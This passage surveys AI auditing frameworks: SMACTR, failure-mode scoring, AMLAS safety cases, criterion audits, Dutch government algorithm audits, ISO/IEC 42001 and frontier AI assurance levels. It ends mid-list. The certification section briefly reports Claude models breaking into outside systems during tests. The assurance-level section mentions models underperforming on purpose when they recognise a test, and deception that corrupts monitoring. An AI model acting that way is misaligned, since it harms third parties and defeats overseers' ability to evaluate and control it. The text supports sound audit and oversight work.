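Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, set out a procedure that a company's own auditors can follow before a product's launch. Most of the team worked at Google. They named the procedure after its stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. (An artifact here is a document or other record.)

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
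|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the product is for and whom it could harm | The company's principles, product requirements, ethical review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built what and how, and start listing possible failures | Map of the people involved, map of the development process, engineering overview, interview notes |
| Artifact collection | Check that the developers' records are complete | Checklist, model card, datasheet |
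| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Test results, ethical risk chart |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and recommend changes | Final failure analysis, repair plan, design history file, summary report |

The product team supplies the principles and requirements. Ideally it also writes the model card, which describes how the model works and for whom, and the datasheet, which describes the training data. The auditors write the reviews, run the tests and produce the final report. The product team and the auditors draw up the repair plan together.

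The auditors can't start testing until the checklist is complete. If a document is missing, they can require the product team to write it or write it themselves. After the reflection stage, the company's leaders decide whether to launch the product, change it or abandon it. Raji and colleagues don't specify how a company chooses which products to audit before an audit begins.

### What came from aircraft, medicine and finance

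Checklists, traceability and the analysis of possible failures come from aerospace. Raji and colleagues warn that people tick boxes without thinking, so they propose that designers describe on the checklist how they assessed a risk rather than just answer yes.

The design history file comes from medical device regulation. American law requires manufacturers to keep records showing how they designed, reviewed, tested and changed a device. They must also state its intended use, which determines how much control the design needs. A tongue depressor is in the lowest risk class and a deep brain implant in the highest. Similarly, an algorithm that could identify either cats or tumours needs more control if it is intended for tumours.

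Raji and colleagues borrowed from finance the idea that internal auditors should have access to people and records throughout a company. Their auditors interview the engineers, partly because decisions that look sensible separately can cause problems together, and the person who chose the dataset may never have spoken to the person who chose the model.

A software auditor would recognise most of this, since the requirements, the checklist and the file of design decisions have close equivalents in NASA's audits. Less familiar would be the social impact assessment and an ethical review that includes independent experts and people from marginalised groups. The biggest difference is that the auditors judge the product against principles such as fairness instead of a specification.

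### A photo booth that waits for a smile

Raji and colleagues illustrate SMACTR with two imaginary projects at Company X, a consultancy whose principles cover transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. One client, Happy-Go-Lucky, runs photo booths and wants the camera to take the picture when the customer smiles.

At the scoping stage, the auditors read the client's request and consider who could be harmed. They judge the stakes to be low because the worst outcome they expect is a dissatisfied or excluded customer. During mapping, they record who worked on the project and list ways the detector could fail. It might not work for people with autism who show emotion differently, people from cultures with other norms about smiling, or anyone who wants a serious photograph.

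The auditors then collect the records. The model card warns that someone could misuse the detector by treating a smile as proof of happiness. The datasheet describes the training photographs, which come from the public CelebA collection. About 58% of the people in them are labelled female, which looks reasonably balanced, but 78% are aged 45 or under.

In the testing stage, the auditors try pictures designed to confuse the detector and find that it performs worse for some underrepresented groups. This disparity could violate the company's fairness principle. The booths also process people's faces, which creates a privacy risk.

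At the reflection stage, Company X could retrain the model on more varied photographs, leave the automatic trigger off unless the customer turns it on with an on-screen switch, and explain how the booth stores pictures. It could then approve the product. An auditor who examined only the model might not have considered adding the switch.

The other client wants software to screen for child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could end in a child's death. Raji and colleagues suggest that Company X might delay or cancel this project.

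### Scoring one possible failure

During mapping, the auditors start a list of failures called a failure modes and effects analysis. For each step in a process, a team writes down how the step could fail, what would cause the failure and what would happen next. The team then scores each failure so it can deal with the worst first.

*Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2024) shows how this works with numbers, using a method from radiotherapy. In its example, a hospital scans a cancer patient, an AI system marks the tumours, and doctors use the marked scan to decide on treatment. One line of the analysis covers a model that misses a tumour because it is not robust.

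The team gives this failure three scores from 1 to 10. Occurrence is how often it happens, where 1 means less than once in 10,000 cases and 10 means more than 5% of cases. The score here is 3, since the hospital expects ordinary scans and no deliberate attacks. Severity gets 8, because the patient may receive the wrong treatment. The last score is for how hard the failure is to detect. It gets 10, the score for failures that staff would catch at most 20% of the time. Multiplying the scores gives the risk priority number:

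3 × 8 × 10 = 240

A hardware failure scores only 1 × 5 × 1 = 5 because it is rare and easy to notice, so the hospital should worry much more about the model than about the computer it runs on.

Mercolli and colleagues chose such pessimistic scores because they assumed the hospital knew nothing about the model's robustness. The scores might be lower if the vendor shared its own risk analysis. The hospital can also change its procedure, for example by requiring two people to sign off on each decision. If that reduced the detection score from 10 to 4, the total would fall to 96.

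Multiplying the scores can mislead, however. A catastrophic failure that almost never happens but that nobody would notice scores 10 × 1 × 10 = 100. A frequent nuisance with a severity of 2, an occurrence of 10 and a detection score of 5 also scores 100, although most people would deal with the catastrophe first.

SMACTR's ethical risk chart combines only likelihood and severity, leaving out how hard a failure is to detect. That seems a mistake for learned models, whose errors are often hard to notice. The ranking model would score very badly on detection, since an employer rarely finds out that someone it rejected would have done the job well.

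The analysis also covers only the failures that somebody thought of. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* describes a case study in radiotherapy planning in which language models suggested 190 possible failures. Researchers discarded 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 that earlier analyses of the same software had missed. Their average risk priority number was only 36, so most were probably minor.

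### Can a company write its own criteria?

Company X's auditors take their criteria from the company itself, whereas a payroll auditor uses the tax authority's tax table. A company can therefore pass its own audit by promising very little.

Raji and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They cite a count of at least 63 initiatives that had published AI principles and note that critics consider such principles vague and hard to enforce. Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki (2024), in *Ethics-based AI auditing*, report a related concern that companies publish abstract principles to whitewash their reputations.

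Raji and colleagues reply that no formal, universal standards existed, so the principles could serve as a "North Star" in the meantime. The audit should also make the principles more concrete, because the auditors have to work out how the product could violate each one. They see internal audits as adding to external ones and leaving records that outside auditors can use later. They acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests, and that an audit can turn into reputation management.

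This is a reasonable defence of starting with principles, but it doesn't solve the problem of thresholds. In the photo-booth example, the detector works less well for some groups, and the company's principles don't determine how large a gap is acceptable. Raji and colleagues raise this question and suggest that the field could develop limits like those in safety engineering. Until it does, a company could choose the limit after seeing its results.

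Auditors could also start from the people a system affects. Laine and colleagues contrast audits that check whether a system follows stated principles with audits that look for harm to people's rights and interests. An auditor who looks for harm can report that older customers get worse service even if the company never promised equal treatment, but someone still has to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

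Company X is fictional, so its two projects provide no evidence that SMACTR works. The best evidence comes from medicine. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, reports that Liu and colleagues adapted SMACTR for medical AI. In 2022 Lauren Oakden-Rayner, who had worked on that adaptation, and other colleagues published an audit of a system that finds hip fractures in X-rays. The system did better than the radiologists in the study, but the audit found that it made more errors on abnormal bones, such as those of patients with Paget's disease, and that its cut-off did not transfer well to another hospital. This is good evidence for the failure analysis and the testing. It is weaker evidence for the interviews and impact assessments, and for whether a company would cancel a profitable product because of its own auditors' findings.

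### Four properties at every stage

Koshiyama and colleagues' framework replaces the company's principles with properties that engineers can measure. In its four parts, developers build and document the system, auditors assess it, someone reduces the risks they find, and the auditors then declare whether the system meets a given standard.

The longer version, *Towards algorithm auditing*, explains why older quality checks are not enough. In the 1980s and 1990s, people who checked AI mostly dealt with expert systems, which imitate specialists by following written rules. They focused mainly on the model and how its developers had built it. Machine learning made the data another source of risk.

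Koshiyama and colleagues divide development into five stages and list checks for four properties at each:

| Stage | Performance and robustness | Bias | Explainability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and task | Accuracy of the data | Balance between groups | How people collected and labelled the data | Data protection impact assessment |
| Preparing the inputs | How developers constructed the inputs | Whether the inputs represent groups fairly | A dictionary of the variables | Whether the model needs each input |
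| Choosing the model | Validation | Fairness limits during training | The model's complexity | Training that limits the influence of any one record |
| Thresholds and reporting | Attempts to fool the model | Measures of bias | Tools that explain its outputs | Attempts to reconstruct the training data |
| Deployment | Checks for drift | Live monitoring of bias | User interface and documentation | Limits on users' queries |

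Akula and Garibay combine the first two stages, leaving four phases: data management, model selection, development and operation. They say an auditor can examine each phase separately. They also ask designers to write down in advance what the algorithm should accomplish, a proposal *Towards algorithm auditing* also makes. The auditor can use this written statement as a partial substitute for a specification.

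For performance and robustness, the system should be accurate, withstand attacks, have a fallback if something goes wrong, and give the same results when someone repeats a test under the same conditions. A software auditor would recognise all of these requirements, along with documentation and version control. Tests for bias are newer, as are privacy tests in which the auditor queries a model to find out whether a particular person's record was in its training data.

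For bias, *Towards algorithm auditing* gives two measures. One is the statistical parity difference, which is the share of group A that the model selects minus the share of group B. The other compares the groups' error rates:

average odds difference = ½ × [(FPR of A − FPR of B) + (TPR of A − TPR of B)]

FPR is the false-positive rate and TPR is the true-positive rate. In the earlier example of conflicting fairness criteria, the model selected 50% of applicants in group A and 20% in group B, so the statistical parity difference is 0.30. The true-positive rate was 80% in both groups, and the false-positive rate was 20% in group A and 5% in group B, so the average odds difference is ½ × (0.15 + 0) = 0.075. If the auditor accepts values between −0.1 and 0.1, the model passes on average odds difference but fails on statistical parity difference.

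The average can also hide differences between groups. Suppose the false-positive rate is 20 percentage points higher in group A and the true-positive rate is 20 points lower. The two differences average to zero, although the model makes both kinds of mistake more often in group A. An auditor should therefore report the two rates separately.

### Trade-offs, repairs and assurance

Improving one property can make another worse. *Towards algorithm auditing* includes a chart of possible settings for an algorithm, with the statistical parity difference limited to between −0.1 and 0.1 and a minimum accuracy of 0.53. Only three of the settings meet both requirements. If the two outcomes are equally common, an accuracy of 0.53 is barely better than tossing a coin, so the example illustrates the method more than a sensible standard. Developers are supposed to find such limits by consulting the business,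 its users, best practice and regulations. This leaves the company with much of the freedom that critics of SMACTR object to.

Improving one property of a model can also improve another. For example, an analysis of which inputs matter most lets a developer cut them from 20 to eight, which makes the model easier to explain and reduces its use of personal data. In another example, a similar analysis of a mortgage model shows that income counts for more when the applicant is a woman, even though the model does not receive the applicant's sex.

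When an auditor finds a problem, the solution may involve changing the algorithm or working with people, such as by training staff. To reduce bias, for example, developers can give some training records more weight, add a fairness constraint to the model's training, or adjust its outputs afterwards, though adjusting scores by group is illegal in American hiring. Most repairs require retraining, so the auditor has to assess the model again, and an auditor who recommended the repair is then judging the results of their own advice.

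In the last part, assurance, the auditors check the system against general and industry standards, and may use a red team to look for unanticipated risks. The company can then monitor the system with a traffic-light display, where green means it complies and performs well, amber means it complies but performs poorly, and red means it doesn't comply. Certification could apply to the system, the engineers or a responsible officer, and insurers might eventually cover the remaining risk. A summary of *Towards algorithm auditing* on the OECD's AI website adds efficacy as a fifth property. It also warns that an audit gives assurance only for the framework or law the auditors used, so a system that passes a bias audit may still break privacy law.

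*Towards algorithm auditing* proposes this framework but reports no trial of it. Two of the paper's authors, Koshiyama and Kazim, co-founded Holistic AI, a company that sells audits. The framework is useful as a list of things to check, but an auditor who completed every box in the table would still have to decide whether the results were good enough.

### The safety case

Safety engineers can make that decision explicit with a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended that operators in the British North Sea submit a safety case for each installation. Engineers also write them for aircraft, railways and software.

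A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. The claim might be that a car's detector recognises pedestrians at crossings in time for the car to brake, and the evidence might be the detector's results on 10,000 test images. The argument explains why those results support the claim, for instance because the images cover every kind of light in which the car will drive and the testers were independent of the developers. Without the argument, a reader can't tell whether 10,000 images are enough. Engineers often diagram safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, which shows each claim, the evidence for it and any assumptions.

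Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, extend this method to components that learn from data. The University of York team wrote the guidance for safety engineers and machine learning developers to use together. Each of its six stages produces part of the safety argument. The process isn't an audit, because the people building the system write the safety case, but it gives an independent auditor a clearly defined argument to examine.

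### AMLAS, from the crossing to the car

The process starts with scoping. Engineers analyse the whole car, identify the hazards and work out how the detector could contribute to them. They then set a safety requirement for the detector. In one of the York team's examples, the detector has to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 metres away. The requirement can be less strict if another sensor also detects pedestrians.

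Next, the team turns this into testable requirements. The detector might have to detect a person with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and locate them to within five pixels, whatever their pose and in all the expected light. Experts review these numbers, or engineers simulate a car that meets them, to check that the car would be safe. Hawkins and colleagues call the difference between what people intend and what they can specify the "semantic gap", and acknowledge that a complete set of requirements is very hard to write.

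In the data management stage, the team also sets requirements for the data, which should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness is hard to achieve. A system that recognises 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction faces 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. The team has to find out which combinations are missing from the data and explain why the gaps are acceptable. As an example of imbalance, Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, whose training data were 93.6% from men.

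The team collects three sets of data. Developers train the model on one and test it on another. The third is for verification, and the developers never see it. The people who collect it look for realistic conditions that could make the model fail, such as an icy road in fog with a car coming the wrong way.

The next stage is model learning. The developers train several candidate models, test them, and record their main decisions in a log. If no candidate meets the requirements, they return to an earlier stage. For example, if a detector fails in bright sunlight, they may have to collect more sunny images and train it again, whereas a programmer whose payroll program fails a test looks for the faulty line of code.

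A model goes on to verification only once its developers consider it ready. Sufficiently independent engineers then check every requirement with the hidden data, a mathematical proof or both. Proofs need careful translation into real operating conditions. For example, a proof that the output stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 0.06 gives a safety engineer very little information about how the model will perform in rain.

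In the last stage, deployment, engineers put the model into the car and test the whole system in realistic situations. They also list the errors they expect and design the car to cope with them. If everyone assumed the detector would work only in daylight, the car has to measure the light and return control to the driver when it gets dark.

In another example, a detector is correct on about 80% of individual camera frames, and the car acts on the majority result from several frames. If the errors were independent, a majority of five frames would be correct about 94% of the time. But consecutive frames look almost the same, and glare that hides a pedestrian in one will probably hide them in the next, so an auditor should ask for a test of the majority vote itself.

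A software auditor would recognise the chain from hazards to requirements to tests, the independent verification and the tests of the finished car. The data requirements and the training log are new, as is hiding test data from developers so that they can't fit the model to those particular examples.

### Where safety cases go wrong

Someone who sets out to prove that a system is safe may stop looking for ways it isn't. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

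AMLAS offers some protection, because it makes assumptions explicit and has people who didn't build the model try to break it. An outside auditor would still have to check that these testers tried hard. AMLAS also takes the acceptable level of risk as an input. For a car, engineers can compare the detector with human drivers. An employer making a similar case for the ranking model would first have to state how many suitable applicants it may wrongly reject, and few employers are likely to put that in writing.

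People have tried AMLAS on complete examples. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a full safety case for the component that recognises pedestrians in an emergency braking system, and counts 34 pieces of evidence that AMLAS produces. This shows that a team can complete all six stages, but the system ran in a simulator under deliberately simple conditions, so the trial provides no evidence that AMLAS prevents accidents on real roads.

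Hawkins and colleagues wrote mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and then stop learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the stages to models that learn by trial and error. Its running example is a vehicle that must reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and spend as little time as possible in unsafe zones. AMLAS would be much harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, because it begins with a description of the system and its environment, and the model's developer can't know most of that information.

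## Frameworks for assurance by outside auditors

Even if the vendor of the ranking model followed SMACTR or wrote a careful safety case, a rejected applicant would still have to trust the vendor's account of the result. Investors were in a similar position until independent accountants began to check companies' books. Several groups have tried to set up the same arrangement for AI, with outside auditors whose conclusions people unconnected to the vendor can rely on.

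### The criterion audit

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) follows accounting practice most closely. It describes a "criterion audit", in which an independent outsider determines whether an algorithmic system meets the requirements of a particular law or standard.

In a financial audit, the company prepares its accounts and the auditor checks them. Lam and colleagues divide the work the same way in what they call indirect verification. The company tests its own system and submits the results, and the auditor judges whether the tests were sound and the evidence is true. In a direct assessment, the auditor runs the tests, which gives better protection against rubber-stamping.

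They prefer indirect verification partly because a company may use hundreds of algorithms, and checking its tests is quicker than repeating them. They also argue that auditors who run the tests themselves may not be independent enough to judge whether the tests were good. The second reason is weaker because financial auditors count stock in the warehouse and ask the bank to confirm balances, and few people think this makes them less independent.

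A criterion audit has four preconditions. The criteria must be standardised and public, so readers know what the auditor looked for. The audit must measure compliance with a specific law or standard rather than good practice in general. Auditors need standardised training and accreditation, and they must publish at least part of the result. Lam and colleagues concede that the training barely exists yet and that auditors mostly learn on the job.

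The audit begins with a questionnaire or interviews about what the system does. The company then submits documents, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion. Next, the auditor checks that the evidence is genuine, for example by reading message logs or watching an employee rerun a calculation. The audit ends with a public report and a certificate that records the outcome.

### From a law to a piece of evidence

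Lam and colleagues all work for BABL AI, an American firm that has used this method since 2022 for audits under New York City's law on hiring tools. The law requires a comparison of how often a tool selects people of each sex and race. They turned the law into 14 criteria, of which eight concern that comparison, three concern governance and three concern the company's assessment of risks. The law doesn't mention the last six, but Lam and colleagues argue that an auditor can't judge the comparison without knowing who made it and what those people were worried about.

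Each criterion has sub-criteria that specify the evidence. One criterion, for example, requires the company to define a positive outcome for an applicant. For the employer with a cut-off of 0.80, the sub-criteria require a justification for that number. They also require the company to list the settings that users can change, state whether each one affects who gets selected, and give reasons for the default values. The employer would therefore have to write down that it chose 0.80 because its recruiters were short of time, and the auditor could ask the recruiters whether that was true.

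Other criteria deal with the numbers. In the earlier example where the model selected 150 of 500 men and 100 of 500 women, the impact ratio (the lower selection rate divided by the higher one) is 20% ÷ 30%, or 0.67. When the ratio is below 0.8, the company has to explain why the group is at a disadvantage. It also has to calculate whether the gap could be due to chance. For samples of 30 or more, the criteria specify this test, in which 0.25 is the selection rate for everyone together:

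z = (0.30 − 0.20) ÷ √[0.25 × 0.75 × (1/500 + 1/500)] ≈ 3.7

If the model selected men and women at the same rate, a z above 2 or below −2 would occur less than 5% of the time, so this gap is very unlikely to be luck. With only 50 men and 50 women, the observed selection rates would give a z of about 1.2, and luck would be a reasonable explanation.

An employer with a ratio of 0.67 can still pass if the auditor accepts its explanation. The auditor checks whether the employer analysed its tool properly, but the criteria set no limit on how unequal the results may be, because the law does not require a tool to pass any test.

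The governance criteria require a person or committee who is accountable for bias, has real influence over changes to the product, and was already doing the job before the audit started. For the risk assessment, Lam and colleagues give an example of why auditors should share their findings. Suppose the company has noted that recruiters mostly contact applicants on the first page of results. The auditor who reads this should tell the colleague checking the impact ratios, because a ratio based on scores alone would not reflect this pattern. An auditor could then catch the problem described earlier, where a recruiter sees only the top ten applicants.

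### The auditor's opinion

Financial auditors give one of four opinions. An unqualified opinion means the accounts are fair, a qualified opinion means they are fair except for a stated problem, and an adverse opinion means they are not fair. An auditor who could not get enough evidence gives a disclaimer and explains why. Investors know what each opinion means and can act on it.

The report of a criterion audit states whether the system met each criterion and gives the overall result, the auditor's formal opinion and the level of assurance. Accountants distinguish limited assurance, where the auditor reports finding no sign that a claim is wrong, from reasonable assurance, where the auditor has done enough work to state that the claim is right.

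Lam and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditing has no accepted set of audit opinions, so readers may not know how much assurance a "pass" gives. The one exception they mention is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires auditors to conclude "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

Their main lesson from practice is about opinion shopping, in which a company looks for the auditor most likely to approve. Almost nothing stops an AI auditor from making its audits easy, and a firm that follows stricter independence rules than the law requires risks losing customers. This can lead to audit-washing, the use of a weak audit to give a system undeserved credibility. They sell audits themselves, so this is a frank admission, but a firm that considers itself strict also has a reason to complain about lax competitors.

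### National audit offices

A government department neither chooses nor pays the national audit office that audits it, so it can't shop for a favourable opinion. The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom have written joint guidance on machine learning. The *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, from Germany's audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, describes it as the first internationally agreed guidance of its kind. The guidance draws on the offices' experience of auditing conventional software projects and includes a catalogue of things to check.

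A model usually sits inside a larger computer system, so auditors still check who can use and change that system, as they would in other IT audits. They also check the project, the data and the model. *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, a summary by Beckstrom, the Norwegian office's chief data scientist, gives examples of these added checks. Auditors can ask whether the agency had a clear goal for the model and, if consultants built it, who will maintain it when they leave. They can also ask whether the developers tested the model on the same data they used for training, and whether they used more personal data than they needed.

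Auditors with the right skills can also use the documentation to reproduce the model and train other kinds of model for comparison. If an agency ranked job applicants with a large neural network that agreed with its recruiters 90% of the time, and the auditor's two-weight formula agreed 89% of the time, the agency would need a good reason to use the network, which is much harder to explain.

Beckstrom thinks auditors don't necessarily need highly specialised knowledge, as long as the agency has ample documentation and staff who understand the model. Britain's National Audit Office is more demanding in *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, expecting auditors to understand machine learning principles, common programming languages and cloud services. The two views are compatible, but agencies with poor documentation probably also have the worst models, so the cases that matter most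 are likely to need specialists.

The British article also describes how such projects go wrong. Developers concentrate on improving one number and neglect fairness or the law. The officials who will use the model fail to tell the developers what they need. Agencies also buy models from outside without learning how to maintain them. A more recent catalogue also covers change control and monitoring in live operation, and comes with a tool for collecting the evidence. The National Audit Office's *AI auditing tool* presents the catalogue as joint work with the other four offices and Brazil's.

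### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), the national audit office, was early to carry out this kind of audit. According to *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, the court's January 2021 report *Understanding Algorithms* examined how far the government was in control of its algorithms, and presented and tested an audit framework. The government had no set of basic requirements of its own. The court grouped its checks under governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, IT management, and ethics.

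In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit applied the framework to nine algorithms at nine organisations (*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*). It chose algorithms in current use, looking for a large effect on citizens or businesses, a high risk of irresponsible use, and a range of policy areas and algorithm types. Some were simple, such as the one that sends traffic fines to the right address. Others made partly automated decisions, for example on housing benefit or Covid support for businesses.

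The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. One decided whether people were medically fit to drive, one matched traffic fines to number plates, and one checked benefit payments for irregularities.

The algorithms of the police, the migration directorate and the identity data office each failed on several counts. The police tried to predict where and when crime was likely, but did not check their system for bias. The identity data office could not verify for itself that its algorithm judged the quality of passport photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination. The identity data office and the migration directorate had both outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing with the suppliers on who was responsible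 for what.

The most common fault, found in six of the nine organisations, was not knowing which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. This problem has nothing to do with machine learning, and Davis's auditors would have recognised it in 1968. In later answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the government said the court concentrates on four kinds of IT control: permissions, changes, the security of components, and continuity.

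Some of the nine algorithms were quite conventional. The housing benefit algorithm, for example, consists of rules that programmers took from legislation, much like the payroll program. According to the government's answers to the Tweede Kamer, the system that holds these rules calculates €15.8 billion in benefits a year for 5.7 million households. The court failed the algorithm because the general IT controls around it were inadequate.

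The court also warned against simply switching algorithms off. After the Social Insurance Bank did this with an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

The junior minister for digitisation promised to work with the organisations to fix the problems. The court found the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying", because they seemed to conflict with the minister's intentions. An audit office can publish its findings and report to parliament, but in this case it depended on ministers to make the organisations act.

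The Algemene Rekenkamer continued to audit algorithms on a smaller scale. The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter from the junior minister, reports that the court was examining three algorithms that year, as in previous years. That is too few to keep up with the government's use of AI. According to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024), a survey by the court found that the government was using or had tested 433 AI systems. The government had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them, and only 5% were in the public register. Government bodies rated 30 systems as high-risk, but the court pointed out that they had an incentive to choose a lower rating, since high-risk systems face strict requirements under the EU's AI Act.

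Audit offices in other countries are likely to face a similar backlog. Public authorities across Europe are moving from pilot projects to full-scale use of AI, according to the foreword to *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), a report from EUROSAI, the European association of audit offices.

### Certified management systems

Companies that want a certificate usually turn to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It applies to an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for developing or using AI. The organisation must set objectives, assess risks, consider how its systems could affect people, check its own performance and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls for areas such as data quality, testing, event logs and suppliers. The organisation states which controls it applies and justifies leaving out the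 rest.

ISO and the electrotechnical body IEC publish the standard, but private certifiers issue the certificates, supervised by national accreditation bodies. An audit normally has two stages. Auditors first review whether the organisation is ready, then examine whether it follows its procedures in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a check at least once a year.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules for these certifiers. It builds on the general rules for certifying management systems, which require certifiers to be impartial and forbid them to sell consultancy on such systems. It adds requirements specific to AI, including what auditors must know about the technology. This makes it harder for a certifier whose staff have only audited information security to start certifying AI management systems.

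Suppose two vendors of ranking models both hold the certificate. Each has an accountable manager, a procedure for testing new versions, a limit that triggers a review, and a signed record of every monthly check. The first vendor's model selects older applicants at 95% of the rate for younger ones, and the second vendor's at 40%. The second vendor set its limit at 30%, so no review takes place. A good auditor might question whether that limit fits the vendor's own assessment of the model's effects on people. But the standard doesn't specify an acceptable gap, and both vendors follow their procedures. If they retrain their models every week, each will release about 156 versions during the life of the certificate, while the certifier visits only a few times.

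Anthropic, for example, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate, and in 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of outside organisations during tests. The certifier never undertook to predict what a particular model would do, so the break-ins do not show that it made a mistake.

The Dutch audit provides the best argument for certification. Many of the failures it found came from unclear agreements with suppliers and unknown access rights, which auditors of management systems look for. Findings about people and procedures also stay valid longer, because these change little while the model can change every week. One certificate can cover hundreds of models, which matters when an audit office audits only three a year. If a model causes harm, a company with complete logs and a named person in charge should find the cause sooner. A buyer can reasonably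 require the certificate as long as somebody also tests the model.

### AI Assurance Levels

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models are harder to audit than a vendor with a single product. They run many versions at once, keep some for internal use, and have secrets that spies would like to steal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors examine such a company as a whole, covering its models, computing hardware and decision-making. They would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

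Their reason is that an auditor can assess the examined system correctly and still misjudge the company. The public version of a model may be well protected while an internal version has wider permissions and fewer safeguards. Or the website may be secure while the model's weights are stored on a badly protected server, from which a thief could take them and run the model without safeguards.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions. They don't measure how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a company is dangerous.

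| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, with the option to switch off filters; selected documents; the company's own statements | Abilities that only sophisticated testing brings out; gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of training logs; records of decisions and incidents; interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud |
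| 3. High | Several years | All models, training data and computing records; any employee or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from the hardware up; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Completely new methods of evasion |

Suppose a developer claims it tested a model for dangerous hacking skills before release. At the first level, auditors spend three weeks running their own tests and report whether they found such skills. At the second, they repeat a sample of the developer's tests, read the release records to see whether anyone ignored a bad result, and check that customers get the model that was tested. They also look for signs that the model underperforms on purpose, which matters if it can recognise a test. At the third level, they follow training runs and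 releases as they happen. At the fourth, the evidence has to convince someone who assumes the developer is cheating, such as a rival government that wants to verify a treaty.

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier developers, meaning those no more than a year behind the best systems. They describe it as the best existing practice in January 2026, and concede that some professions would not call it an audit. The second level is their near-term goal for the leading companies, perhaps those that have released a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. They expected it to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought the third level might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

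They roughly estimate that the first level would cost $300,000 to $600,000, the second $1 million or more, and the others several million dollars a year. From the third level up, someone other than the audited company would have to pay, which would remove the main incentive behind opinion shopping.

The upper levels depend on techniques that don't yet work at the necessary scale. The hardest problem is completeness, or making sure that no model has been hidden from the auditors. One approach is compute accounting, or tracking what a company's chips were used for. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its records account for 70 million of them, the other 2 million are too few for a secret training run that needs 20 million, although they might be enough to fine-tune an existing model. But a dishonest company could record a secret training run as ordinary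 work for customers. Auditors would need proof that the chips did the calculations in the records, and researchers are still developing methods for this.

Auditors need to run confidential tests without the auditor or the developer seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and AISI have tried a system for this, but only with small models that were not in commercial use. Auditors can sometimes detect from a model's answers that its weights have changed, but there is little research on detecting changes to its instructions or filters. Zero-knowledge proofs could help with several of these problems once they need less computing power.

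Some of the missing measures need no new technology and seem worth starting before the cryptography is ready. Companies could pay rewards to employees who report hidden models, and auditors could work permanently on site, as American supervisors do at the largest banks and at nuclear power plants.

The proposal's criteria have a large gap. Auditors would judge a company against its own policies, regulations and industry practice, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing regulations contain few substantive safety standards. An auditor at the fourth level could therefore establish almost beyond doubt that a company follows its own policy, even if that policy is weak. Several co-authors also work for organisations whose main work is testing models, and could gain from more demand for audits.

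### A prototype and its first tests

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University designed a process for more ordinary AI systems and tried it on two. They designed it for outsiders because most existing guidance, including ISO/IEC 42001, is mainly for organisations that want to govern themselves. They call the process assurance rather than auditing because they associate audits with punishment after the fact, but it would still count as an audit under the IEEE definition if an independent examiner carried it out against stated criteria.

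The prototype has four parts. A responsibility matrix shows how far each group, from leaders and developers to users and the people affected, should be involved at each stage of a project. An interview protocol gives the questions for each group. A maturity matrix describes four standards of work, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", for each aspect of a project, and auditors apply it separately to the process and to the outcome. A report template then turns these ratings into one of four grades for the whole system:

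1. The auditors had too little access to judge.
2. The system falls short of baseline expectations in the industry.
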